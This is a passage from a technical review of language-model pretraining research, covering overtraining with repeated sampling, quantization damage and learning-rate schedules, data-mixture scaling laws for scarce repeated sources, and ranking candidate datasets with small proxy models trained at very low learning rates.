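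The 0.05% figure is partly luck. It rises to 10.64% when the fit excludes the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Individual tasks were also much harder to predict than the average. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the forecast was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. A developer can use this method to check that a smaller, longer-trained model is about as good overall, but not that it is as good at a particular task.

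### Many attempts at each question

Sardana's objective assumes that a model answers each request once. Some systems instead generate many answers and keep one that passes a check, and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues add this to the choice of model size. They look for the N, D and number of attempts k that give the best result under two separate limits:

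6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget for each token of the answer

They measure success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and predict it in two ways. The first adds a term G/k^γ to the standard loss formula, which then describes the negative logarithm of pass@k. The second predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. A model with a 50% chance on every question scores 75% with two attempts, but a model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others stays at 50% however many attempts it gets.

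The team fitted both versions to 106 models of 5 to 901 million parameters, most of them from Porian's study, and tested them on eight simple tasks. Both versions implied far smaller models and much longer training than the usual rule. The team then refitted both versions to only the 85 existing models and predicted the results of the new, heavily overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the version based on loss and 8.4% for the other, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

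The table shows three of the eight tasks, for a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9. The ratios and numbers of attempts follow from the budgets.

| Task | Model | Tokens per parameter | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 37 million, overtrained | 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |
| | 455 million, conventional | 21 | 2 | 27.3% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million, overtrained | 600 | 12 | 14.6% |
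| | 901 million, conventional | 5 | 1 | 5.8% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 149 million, overtrained | 190 | 7 | 0.14% |
| | 611 million, conventional | 11 | 2 | 0.07% |

An overtrained model scored highest on all eight tasks, and on six of them that model had 37 million parameters. But much of the advantage comes from the scoring, which counts 27 attempts as a success if any of them is right. This makes sense for code or mathematics when a program can check the answers, but in an ordinary conversation nobody may know which answer to keep. The comparison was also weak on five tasks, where the best conventional model had 901 million parameters and only about 5 training tokens per parameter, well below the usual 20. All the new runs used one untuned set of hyperparameters, which may not have suited every model size equally well.

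Roberts's team also fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks. The overtrained models still performed better, although the best ratio moved somewhat back towards the usual one, consistent with evidence that overtraining makes later fine-tuning harder. On the science questions in SciQ, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters reached 66.8% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for a conventional model with 347 million. The team did not test reinforcement learning, which often trains a model to succeed on the first attempt and could make further attempts less valuable. It is plausible that overtraining would also help larger models, but the evidence for ratios in the thousands comes only from very small models on easy tasks.

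### Storing the model in fewer bits

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. Training commonly uses 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the parameters take a quarter of the memory, and the model often generates text faster because the chip has less data to read for each token. But rounding the parameters raises the loss, and may raise it more in overtrained models.

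Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this in a study of 465 training runs. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, then quantized the finished models. The added loss followed

added loss = C_T × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/γ)

where P is the number of bits and C_T and γ are fitted constants. Doubling the training text increases the damage by about 42%, so beyond some point further training makes the quantized model worse. At 8 bits, that point is too far away to matter. Kumar's team estimate that the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits for models with well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, and dominates below that.

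*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) derives a similar law from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. It predicts that storing a 7-billion-parameter model in 4 bits will raise its loss by 0.2 if the model was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, and that a 70-billion-parameter model will see the same increase at 17 trillion. If this is right, it seriously weakens the case for small, heavily overtrained models. But the checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so even the first prediction is for a model trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as any in the data.

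In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that both studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the amount of training data. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply only when the learning rate fell. Under Kumar's law, the damage would have tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

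In a controlled test, a 160-million-parameter model was trained with the learning rate lowered at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization degraded all the finished models by about the same amount. With Kumar's cosine schedule, the damage grew with the amount of training text. With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

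This is probably because the model settles into a narrower valley of the loss as the learning rate falls, and a small change to the parameters does more harm there. Kumar's team had checked their result with a linear decay on their smallest model, but that schedule also lowers the learning rate by the end of each run, so the check cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The later evidence is stronger because it includes real production runs and experiments that varied only the schedule.

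Long training may still make quantization harder in practice. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate reduces the damage from quantization, but according to the theory of Schaipp and colleagues, longer runs need lower peak rates. Averaging checkpoints also reduced the damage. In one experiment, the averaged model from a run with a constant learning rate had a higher loss at full precision than models trained with learning rate decay, but a lower loss once stored in 3 bits. A team that compares schedules only at full precision could therefore choose the wrong one for a model it will quantize.

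If the damage is too large, developers can use quantization-aware training, in which the model experiences the rounding during training and adapts to it. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, studied how much of a run to spend this way, with models of 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters. Earlier work had recommended 10%. They found that the best share grows with training length, and fitted it as

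best share = e^(−6.73 / ln S), where S = 8D/(N × P)

S is the number of training tokens for each byte of stored parameters. For a 4-bit model, the formula gives 16% at 20 tokens per parameter and 44% at 1,900, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. The finished 4-bit and 6-bit models came close to full-precision models trained on the same number of tokens, but the remaining gap may widen in longer runs. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the damage at 4 bits grew with the amount of training text, although it rounded the model's internal signals as well as its parameters and did so from the start of training.

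These results affect the choice of model size because memory depends on the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Eight gigabytes can hold 8 billion parameters at 8 bits or 16 billion at 4. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models gave the best accuracy under difficult conditions for a fixed total of bits, because the benefit of more parameters outweighed the rounding error. A developer limited by memory should therefore consider a larger 4-bit model before overtraining a smaller 8-bit one.

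*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantizing to 4 bits usually preserves performance, quantizing to 2 bits often damages it broadly, and the effect of 3 bits depends strongly on the task, the method and the size of the model. Larger models degrade less, partly because rounding errors grow less as they pass from layer to layer. Tests on small proxy models may therefore exaggerate the damage to a large target model, while tests on an unfinished run with a high learning rate will understate it.

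## Setting the data mixture when good data must be repeated

The best sources of text are often too small to supply a long training run without repetition. A developer chooses what share of the training tokens comes from each source. For a small source, this share and the length of the run determine how many times the model trains on the same text. A mixture that works best in a short experiment can therefore be badly wrong for the longer target run.

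### How developers choose a mixture

Following a fixed rule is the way to set the mixture that takes the least compute. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such rules. Proportional sampling gives each source a share equal to its share of the available text. Temperature sampling raises these shares to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, which gives small sources a larger share when T is above 1. With T = 3.33, the value used for the multilingual model XLM-R, a language with 1% of the text in a two-language collection would get about 20% of the training tokens. UniMax spreads training evenly over the sources but limits the number of passes over each.

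Other methods use small proxy models. Some optimize the mixture on a small model and apply it unchanged to the target run, which works only if mixtures rank in roughly the same order at both model sizes. Others train small models on many mixtures, fit a formula to the losses, and use the formula to calculate the best mixture.

### A law for sources that never run out

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the mixture to Hoffmann's loss formula. If h_i is the share of source i, their additive law is

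L = E + 1/(Σ C_i × h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on one kind of text, such as Wikipedia articles. C_i measures how much source i helps with that text, and γ_i determines how the benefit changes with the source's share. A developer who cares about several kinds of text fits a separate law for each and looks for the shares that give the lowest total loss.

The shares appear in only one term of the additive law, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length. The team's joint law drops this restriction by making A and B depend on the mixture:

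A = (Σ a_i × h_i)^p and B = (Σ b_i × h_i)^q

Here a_i, b_i, p and q are further fitted constants. A source can now affect how much the model gains from more parameters or more data, so the best mixture can change with scale. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33.

The team fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 46 billion tokens from the seven sources in SlimPajama, a public text collection. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures of up to 150 billion tokens.

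| Text on which the loss is measured | Error, additive law | Error, joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law was slightly more accurate on average but worse on five of the seven sources. The small runs took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, four times the compute of training the 7-billion-parameter model once. Most of these runs were probably unnecessary, because in a separate analysis the team needed only about 10 mixtures for four sources and 20 for six or eight.

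To test whether the mixtures transfer to larger models, Shukor's team trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. One used the mixture predicted from small runs to give the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset for aligning models. It scored 58 on a broad set of benchmark tasks and 37% on the MMLU exam. A model trained on equal shares scored 53 and 30%, and one trained on SlimPajama's natural proportions scored 52 and 25%, the MMLU score expected from guessing. The predicted mixture was clearly better than either default, but the team did not search for the best mixture at 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how close the prediction came to it.

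The learning-rate schedule seems to affect the best mixture much less than it affects the loss. With four sources, the best shares were 34%, 17%, 32% and 17% at a constant learning rate and 35%, 18%, 30% and 17% with a cosine schedule. A more serious limitation is that both laws assume an endless supply of new text from every source, which Shukor and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality data.

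### What another pass is worth

A common rule of thumb is that training on a dataset for about four passes works nearly as well as training once on four times as much new text. The rule comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They trained the largest model once on 178 billion tokens of new text and once with four passes over 44 billion tokens. The final loss was only 0.5% higher with the repeated text.

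To predict the effect of more passes, the team replaced the number of training tokens D in the loss formula with a smaller, effective number:

D_eff = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−(P−1)/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and P is the number of passes over them. The constant 15 is fitted and describes how quickly repeated text loses its value.

| Passes | Equivalent passes over new text | Average value of a repeated token |
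|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8.6 | 7.0 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |

In the formula, the text's effective size is at most 16 times its actual size, however often the model sees it. The formula also never predicts that further passes will do harm. In the experiments, though, some runs that repeated data heavily got worse partway through, including one with 44 passes, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

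Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and compared each repeated run with real runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one, which agrees with the earlier formula. Later passes lost value much faster than the formula implies. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about

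2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

This is roughly five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Under the earlier formula, it would be about 25 passes at any training length.

The extra loss from repetition, compared with the same amount of training on new text, followed another simple law:

extra loss = 0.0203 × ((P − 1) × N/U)^1.07

A given number of passes over the same text does more harm when the model is large relative to the text, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about model size. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Four passes may therefore be too many for a large model with little text and too few for a small model.

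The spacing of the repeats also matters. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the training run.

### How a short run changes the number of passes

Suppose a developer has a high-quality source of 117 million tokens and plans to give it 10% of a 10-billion-token run. The model will read a billion tokens from this source, repeating it about 8.5 times. To test the plan with less compute, the developer trains for one sixteenth as long, or 625 million tokens, with the same 10% share. The model now reads only 62.5 million tokens from the source, about half of it, so the short run involves no repetition.

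This makes a large share of good data look better than it is. A 234-million-token run trained entirely on the source would see it only twice, which does almost no harm. A 3.74-billion-token run with the same mixture would see it 32 times.

The developer can fix this by shrinking the source by the same factor as the run. With one sixteenth of the source, or about 7.3 million tokens, 62.5 million training tokens again amount to about 8.6 passes. The number of passes is the source's share of the training data times the training length, divided by the size of the source, so cutting the length and the source by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The developers of MiniMax-01, a large language model, used this method to choose their data. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, then tested how much of the error in small mixture experiments this method removes.

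### Testing the remedy

Zhou's team mixed one small, high-quality source with FineWeb, a web collection large enough that no run repeated it. The small source was either WikiText, 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles, or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. The target run was about 3.8 billion tokens long. For each of five model sizes, the team varied the small source's share in steps of 5 percentage points to find the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out text from that source. They did the same for runs about a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half as long, both with the whole source and with the source cut in the same proportion as the run.

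When the short runs were all one length, the team used the best mixture at that length as the prediction, and when there were several lengths, they extrapolated the trend. For the model with 1.17 billion parameters and no repetition control, the best mixture was 100% WikiText (2.0 passes over the dataset) in the shortest run and 70% (2.8 passes) in a run twice as long. If the number of passes keeps growing by the same factor with each doubling of the run, it reaches 7.7 at the target length, which corresponds to a WikiText share of 24%. The true optimum was 15%.

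The table shows the error in the predicted share of WikiText, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Parameters | Best WikiText share | No control, one length | No control, two | No control, four | Control, one length | Control, two | Control, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 124 million | 35% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
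| 345 million | 20% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 757 million | 15% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With short runs of a single length, controlling repetition reduced the error for the largest model from 0.85 to 0.10. For PubMed, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.15. A team that can do only one set of short runs should match the number of passes.

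The advantage of control mostly disappears once there is a second length. Two uncontrolled lengths already reduced the largest model's error to 0.09, and they did better than two controlled lengths at most sizes. The remaining benefit of control is that it needs fewer tokens to test each mixture. The shortest run uses 6% of the target run's tokens, and the two shortest together use 19%. Using one controlled length instead of two uncontrolled ones therefore saves about two thirds of the tokens used in the search, which is useful but much less dramatic than the difference between 0.85 and 0.10.

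For the smallest model, control raised the error of the single-length prediction from 0.25 to 0.55. This model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText at the target length. Zhou and colleagues explain that cutting the source to a sixteenth leaves too few different tokens for a model that needs so many passes.

A milder form of the same problem affects the larger models. In all ten combinations of model size and source, the share of good data chosen from the shortest controlled run was too low. For the largest model it was 5% WikiText instead of 15%, so an error of 0.10 meant using a third of the right amount. Chai and Xiong's formula for the critical number of passes may explain why. If it also holds for mixtures, a run one sixteenth as long tolerates only about half as many passes, because the model has had much less training per parameter. Keeping the number of passes the same therefore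 overstates the harm of repetition, while ignoring repetition understates it. A team that runs both could expect the right share to lie between the two answers.

The test also leaves some doubt about whether its results apply to production runs. The 1.17-billion-parameter model saw only about 3 tokens per parameter in its target run, far below the ratios in production. The 30-million-parameter model came closest, with about 125 per parameter, but control failed for that model. The team judged mixtures only by the loss on the high-quality text, so a mixture that lowered that loss but weakened general web knowledge would still have counted as better.

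When Zhou's team combined three sources, WikiText, PubMed and FineWeb, a single controlled length was not enough to find the best mixture. The mixture from the shortest runs gave a loss 0.08 to 0.09 above the lowest. Two controlled lengths were enough to find the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model, but for the 124-million-parameter model it took four to get within about 0.001 of the lowest loss.

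### When the model grows as well

In these experiments, the short and long runs always used the same model size, but most proxy models are much smaller than their targets. The table shows that the best mixture also depends on model size. At the full training length, the best share of WikiText was 75% for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, and 15% for the largest. A developer who trained the smallest model on the full 3.74 billion tokens would have matched the repetition exactly but still chosen a WikiText share 60 percentage points too high for the largest model.

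The best mixture can depend on model size even without repetition. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, assume that a model divides a limited capacity among the things it has to learn. From this they derive

L = C + Σ K_i/(w_i^α_i × M^β_i)

M is the model size. The sum runs over a few hidden components of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning, and w_i is component i's weight in the mixture. The other letters are fitted constants. Each component has its own β_i, so as the model grows, some parts of the loss fall faster than others and the best mixture changes.

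The team saw this in models trained on a fixed mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from a small to a large model reduced the loss on the knowledge data 4.3 times as much as going from a small to a medium one, but only 2.4 times as much on mathematics.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives a more detailed theory, which treats each source as a collection of skills, some common to all sources and others rare and specific to one. The sources compete for the model's capacity to learn rare skills. If this were the only effect, the best training mixture would match the mixture of tasks the developer cares about. But the model also learns each skill imperfectly from a limited number of examples, so the best mixture gives more weight to sources that are harder to learn. This effect shrinks as the training data grows, so the best mixture also depends on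 the length of the run. In a test on 17 sources and 64 models with a billion parameters each, the theory predicted losses on new mixtures with an average error of 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for Shukor's additive law, and used far fewer constants.

*AutoScale*, a 2024 paper on choosing mixtures, found that mixtures that work well at small training budgets may lose their advantage at larger ones. Its method therefore finds good mixtures at small budgets and extrapolates how each source's share should change as the budget grows. With GPT-2 Large, this reduced perplexity 28% faster than the other methods tested.

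These findings do not necessarily contradict Shukor's evidence that mixtures transfer, because the experiments compared different things. Shukor's team compared mixtures from small runs against simple defaults, while Li, Gu and Zhang also compared them against mixtures adjusted for model size. Li, Gu and Zhang studied mid-training. They fitted their law on mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active at a time) and applied it to one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). According to the law, larger models should be trained on a mixture with more general knowledge and less mathematics and code.

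| Source of the mixture | Weighted average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Human design, chosen by trials on the large model | 0.496 |
| Best mixture for small models, used unchanged | 0.514 |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 0.526 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 |

The unchanged small-model mixture beat the human design, as Shukor's results suggest it would, but it was 1.8 points worse than the mixture adjusted for size. Shukor's law came within 0.6 points of the capacity-aware law. Even that gap may not be due entirely to the formula, because the team planned the capacity-aware law's small runs better, with more of them at the smallest and largest sizes.

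An error in the mixture can also matter less than its size suggests, because the loss often changes little with each source's share near the optimum. Zhou's team could not reliably distinguish 15% WikiText from 20% in their largest model. Shukor's additive and joint laws gave different mixtures for models of text and images, but the resulting models were about equally good. A mixture chosen using small models is therefore a reasonable starting point when every source is plentiful. It is much less trustworthy when a source is scarce, because the larger model will usually need fewer passes over that source.

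### A mixture law for scarce sources

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, combined a mixture law with the diminishing value of repetition. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters, each on a limited target source and an unlimited general one. The target source was German text mixed with English in one set of experiments and mathematical web pages in another. If h is the target source's share, U its size and P = hD/U the number of passes over it, the effective amount of data is

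D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−(P−1)/r))]

The first part counts the general text, which is always new. The second uses Muennighoff's formula for the repeated text, with a fitted constant r instead of 15, and τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one. For a fixed model size, the loss on the target text is then

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h

where γ × h is a penalty for giving the target source a large share.

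Sedova's team found that the best number of passes over the target source reached 15 to 20, and they attribute the contrast with the usual limit of four to the steady supply of new general text. This is plausible, but the two figures also measure different things. Muennighoff's team found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, whereas 15 to 20 passes give the lowest loss when no more target text exists. Muennighoff's team also found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, without any general text.

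Zhou's larger models did best with only about five passes, possibly because their training was short. They were trained on 3 to 5 tokens per parameter, while Sedova's team used about 100, and in Chai and Xiong's experiments repetition did less harm when training was longer.

The law worked well when model size stayed the same. When it was fitted to the first half of training, it explained 95% of the variation in loss in the second half for German and 88% for mathematics, with more weight on the heavily repeated runs. A version that ignored repetition explained 78% for both. The better predictions also led to better mixtures. In the median case, following the law wasted 26% of training tokens compared with the best mixture, while ignoring repetition wasted 88%.

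Predictions for larger models were considerably weaker. When the team added model size to the law, fitted it to the smaller models and tested it on the largest, it explained 65% of the variation for German and 73% for mathematics. The version that ignored repetition explained 59% and 71%, so accounting for repetition hardly helped. In these runs, larger models reached lower losses but overfitted after fewer passes, and the formula seems to capture this only partly. The increase in model size was also far smaller than the step from a typical proxy to a production model.

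Repetition also affects how strictly a developer should filter the data. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and used the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the target source. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, because the smaller set had to be repeated far more often. The top 5% worked best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it at around 5 billion tokens. A team that tested its filters in runs shorter than that would have chosen one too strict for longer runs.

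### Choosing a mid-training mixture

In mid-training, developers can test mixtures on a model that already exists. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, avoid training a separate model for each one:

1. Starting from the same pretrained model, train one copy on each kind of data, such as mathematics or code, for up to 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate.
2. Average the copies' weights in different proportions and test each merged model on benchmarks.
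3. Fit a model that predicts the scores from the proportions, and use the best proportions as the shares in the data mixture.

The method works because each copy of the model moves only a short distance from the starting point. Training on a mixture then moves the weights by roughly the average of the movements that each kind of data would cause alone, weighted by its share. In 12 full mid-training runs with different mixtures, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the real one, though the correlation was lower for some skills, such as language understanding (0.72).

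After 200 billion tokens of mid-training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 58.4 with the chosen mixture, compared with 57.9 with a mixture the company's data team had tuned by hand. The search used 20 billion training tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for the manual tuning. The mixture chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model also beat the manual one when used unchanged on a 16-billion-parameter model.

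This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but a weak test of the effect of model size. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design with 1.4 billion parameters active per token, so they differ in total size but not in computation per token. The comparison was again with a manually chosen data mixture, not the best one for the larger model.

The search may also misjudge scarce sources. If a 5-billion-token source makes up 10% of a 200-billion-token run, the model goes through it four times, while a copy trained on that source for 5 billion tokens goes through it only once. The developers could shorten the source for the search, as Zhou's team did, but they did not report testing this.

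## Ranking datasets with small proxy models

Choosing a mixture is one case of the wider problem of choosing between datasets. A developer may have several versions of a web collection, each filtered differently, and can afford to train the large model on only one. The small runs then only have to rank the candidates correctly, not predict their losses. Suppose a large model would reach a loss of 2.30 on dataset A and 2.32 on dataset B. Forecasts of 2.50 for A and 2.52 for B would be about 9% too high but would still lead the developer to choose A, while forecasts of 2.315 and 2.305 would be within 0.7% of the true losses but lead the developer to choose B.

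The usual measure of success is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset wins with small models as with large ones. Guessing gives 50%. Decision accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

### A test with 25 datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds. The datasets were well-known web collections and variants of them that removed some sources, used stricter filters or changed the proportions. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why developers rarely check how the datasets they rejected would have done.

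The team ranked datasets by the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking them with 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the compute, put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the same order. Some of the roughly 60 pairs in the wrong order were probably near ties. For some datasets, the standard deviation between random seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks, so even an average over three large models can be off by more than a point. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, counts a mistake between two nearly equal datasets as heavily as a mistake between two that differ by several points.

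Unfinished runs ranked the datasets as accurately as finished runs of smaller models that had used the same compute, probably because the learning-rate schedule was the same for every dataset.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each dataset and ranking the datasets by their extrapolated scores. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets by the scores of models of one size. A likely reason is that each dataset's fitted curve has its own error, which doesn't cancel in a comparison. The result is disappointing because only extrapolation can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, and the team often saw such crossovers.

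### What to measure in the small models

The compute needed to choose well between datasets varied widely by benchmark. On the ARC-Easy science questions, models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute ranked the datasets fairly well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the large runs themselves did better than guessing.

For the smallest models, the probability they gave to the correct answer was at least as good for ranking datasets as their accuracy, the share of questions they got right. With this measure, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to rank more than 80% of pairs of datasets correctly on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests that small models cannot pass at all. Using probability did not help with two mathematics tests. For models closer to the target size, accuracy was the better guide. This may be because the probability of an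 answer mostly depends on whether the model has seen text on that subject, while accuracy also depends on rejecting the wrong answers, which small models do poorly.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) used the same models to work out why some benchmarks rank datasets better than others. It defined signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. A benchmark can therefore be useless for ranking datasets because models trained on different datasets score about the same on it, or because a model's score varies too much between checkpoints.

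This suggests some easy improvements. Ranking datasets by the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratio gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using all 57. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised it by 2.4 points on an average of 30 tasks. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte (the loss on the correct answer, divided by its length) had a larger effect. For 150-million-parameter models, it raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-task average, and from 74.3% to 95.3% on HellaSwag. However, Heineman and colleagues apply the same measure to the small and the large models, so part of the gain comes from predicting something easier, and a developer who cares about the large model's accuracy may gain less.

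In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave small models worked solutions written by a much larger one. They measured how often the next token of the solution was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving common tokens more weight. With this measure, models of 4 million parameters ranked over 85% of pairs of datasets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. The team chose the measure from 80 candidates because it did best on the same 25 datasets, so its accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

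### A ranking that depends on the learning rate

All these comparisons used the same training settings for models of the same size, whatever the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this practice can rank datasets wrongly. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version from which they had removed more documents with repeated phrases. At one learning rate, the original DCLM had the lower validation loss and the higher average score on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, also a normal choice for a model of this size, the stricter version did better on both measures. The original seems to work better at lower learning rates and the stricter version at higher ones, so whoever sets the rate unknowingly determines which dataset ranks higher.

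The same thing happened with billion-parameter models. The team mixed text that a quality filter rated highly with text it rated poorly, in six proportions. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% highly rated text looked best. When the team trained each mixture at its own best learning rate, the one with 50% was best by more than 0.05.

A simple calculation shows how such reversals can arise. For one training step with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

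−η × a + ½ × η² × b

where a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and b = ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss, ∇ℓ_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. a is large when a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. b measures how sharply the validation loss curves upwards along that step, and this curvature makes a long step overshoot. Noise from the choice of batch has the same effect as a larger b.

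Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 4. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 on A and 0.0088 on B, so A looks better. With η = 0.05, it falls by 0.0375 on A and 0.0400 on B, so B looks better. The order changes at

η = 2 × (a_A − a_B)/(b_A − b_B)

which is 0.033 in this example. The more alike two datasets are in a, the lower the rate at which their order can change, so close variants of one collection are the most likely to be misranked.

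### Training with a very small learning rate

Since the second term grows with the square of the learning rate, it almost vanishes when the rate is very small. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxy models at a rate of about 10^−5 to 10^−6, one or two orders of magnitude below normal, and ranking the datasets by the models' validation loss. Models trained this way perform poorly, but they are used only to compare datasets.

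The team tested this on 23 datasets, including parts and mixtures of the Pile (an older collection from many sources), three web collections, and versions with different filtering and deduplication. The target models had 774 million or 1 billion parameters. For each dataset, the team tuned the target by searching a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter targets was below 0.75 at normal learning rates, but above 0.92 at very small rates for all three families of proxy models. It exceeded 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and the tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

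The rankings also settled early. With a very small learning rate, a 70-million-parameter proxy reached a correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of its 11,000 steps, so the method can use less compute than the usual one and be more reliable.

A further experiment supports the explanation. The team added up the value of a over the first 2,000 steps of training. Even at normal learning rates, this sum had a correlation of about 0.88 with the losses of the tuned large models, while the correlation for the proxies' own losses fell below 0.4. The proxies' training still contained information about which dataset was better, but the effects of larger steps had hidden it in their losses.

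### How far to trust the remedy

Wang and colleagues also prove that training with a small enough learning rate ranks two datasets correctly, but for a much simpler model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the second is trained. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and one correct output for each input, whereas many words can follow the same text. It also assumes that fitting the training data perfectly is ultimately the best way to lower the validation loss. The network must be wide, and wider still if the datasets are close.

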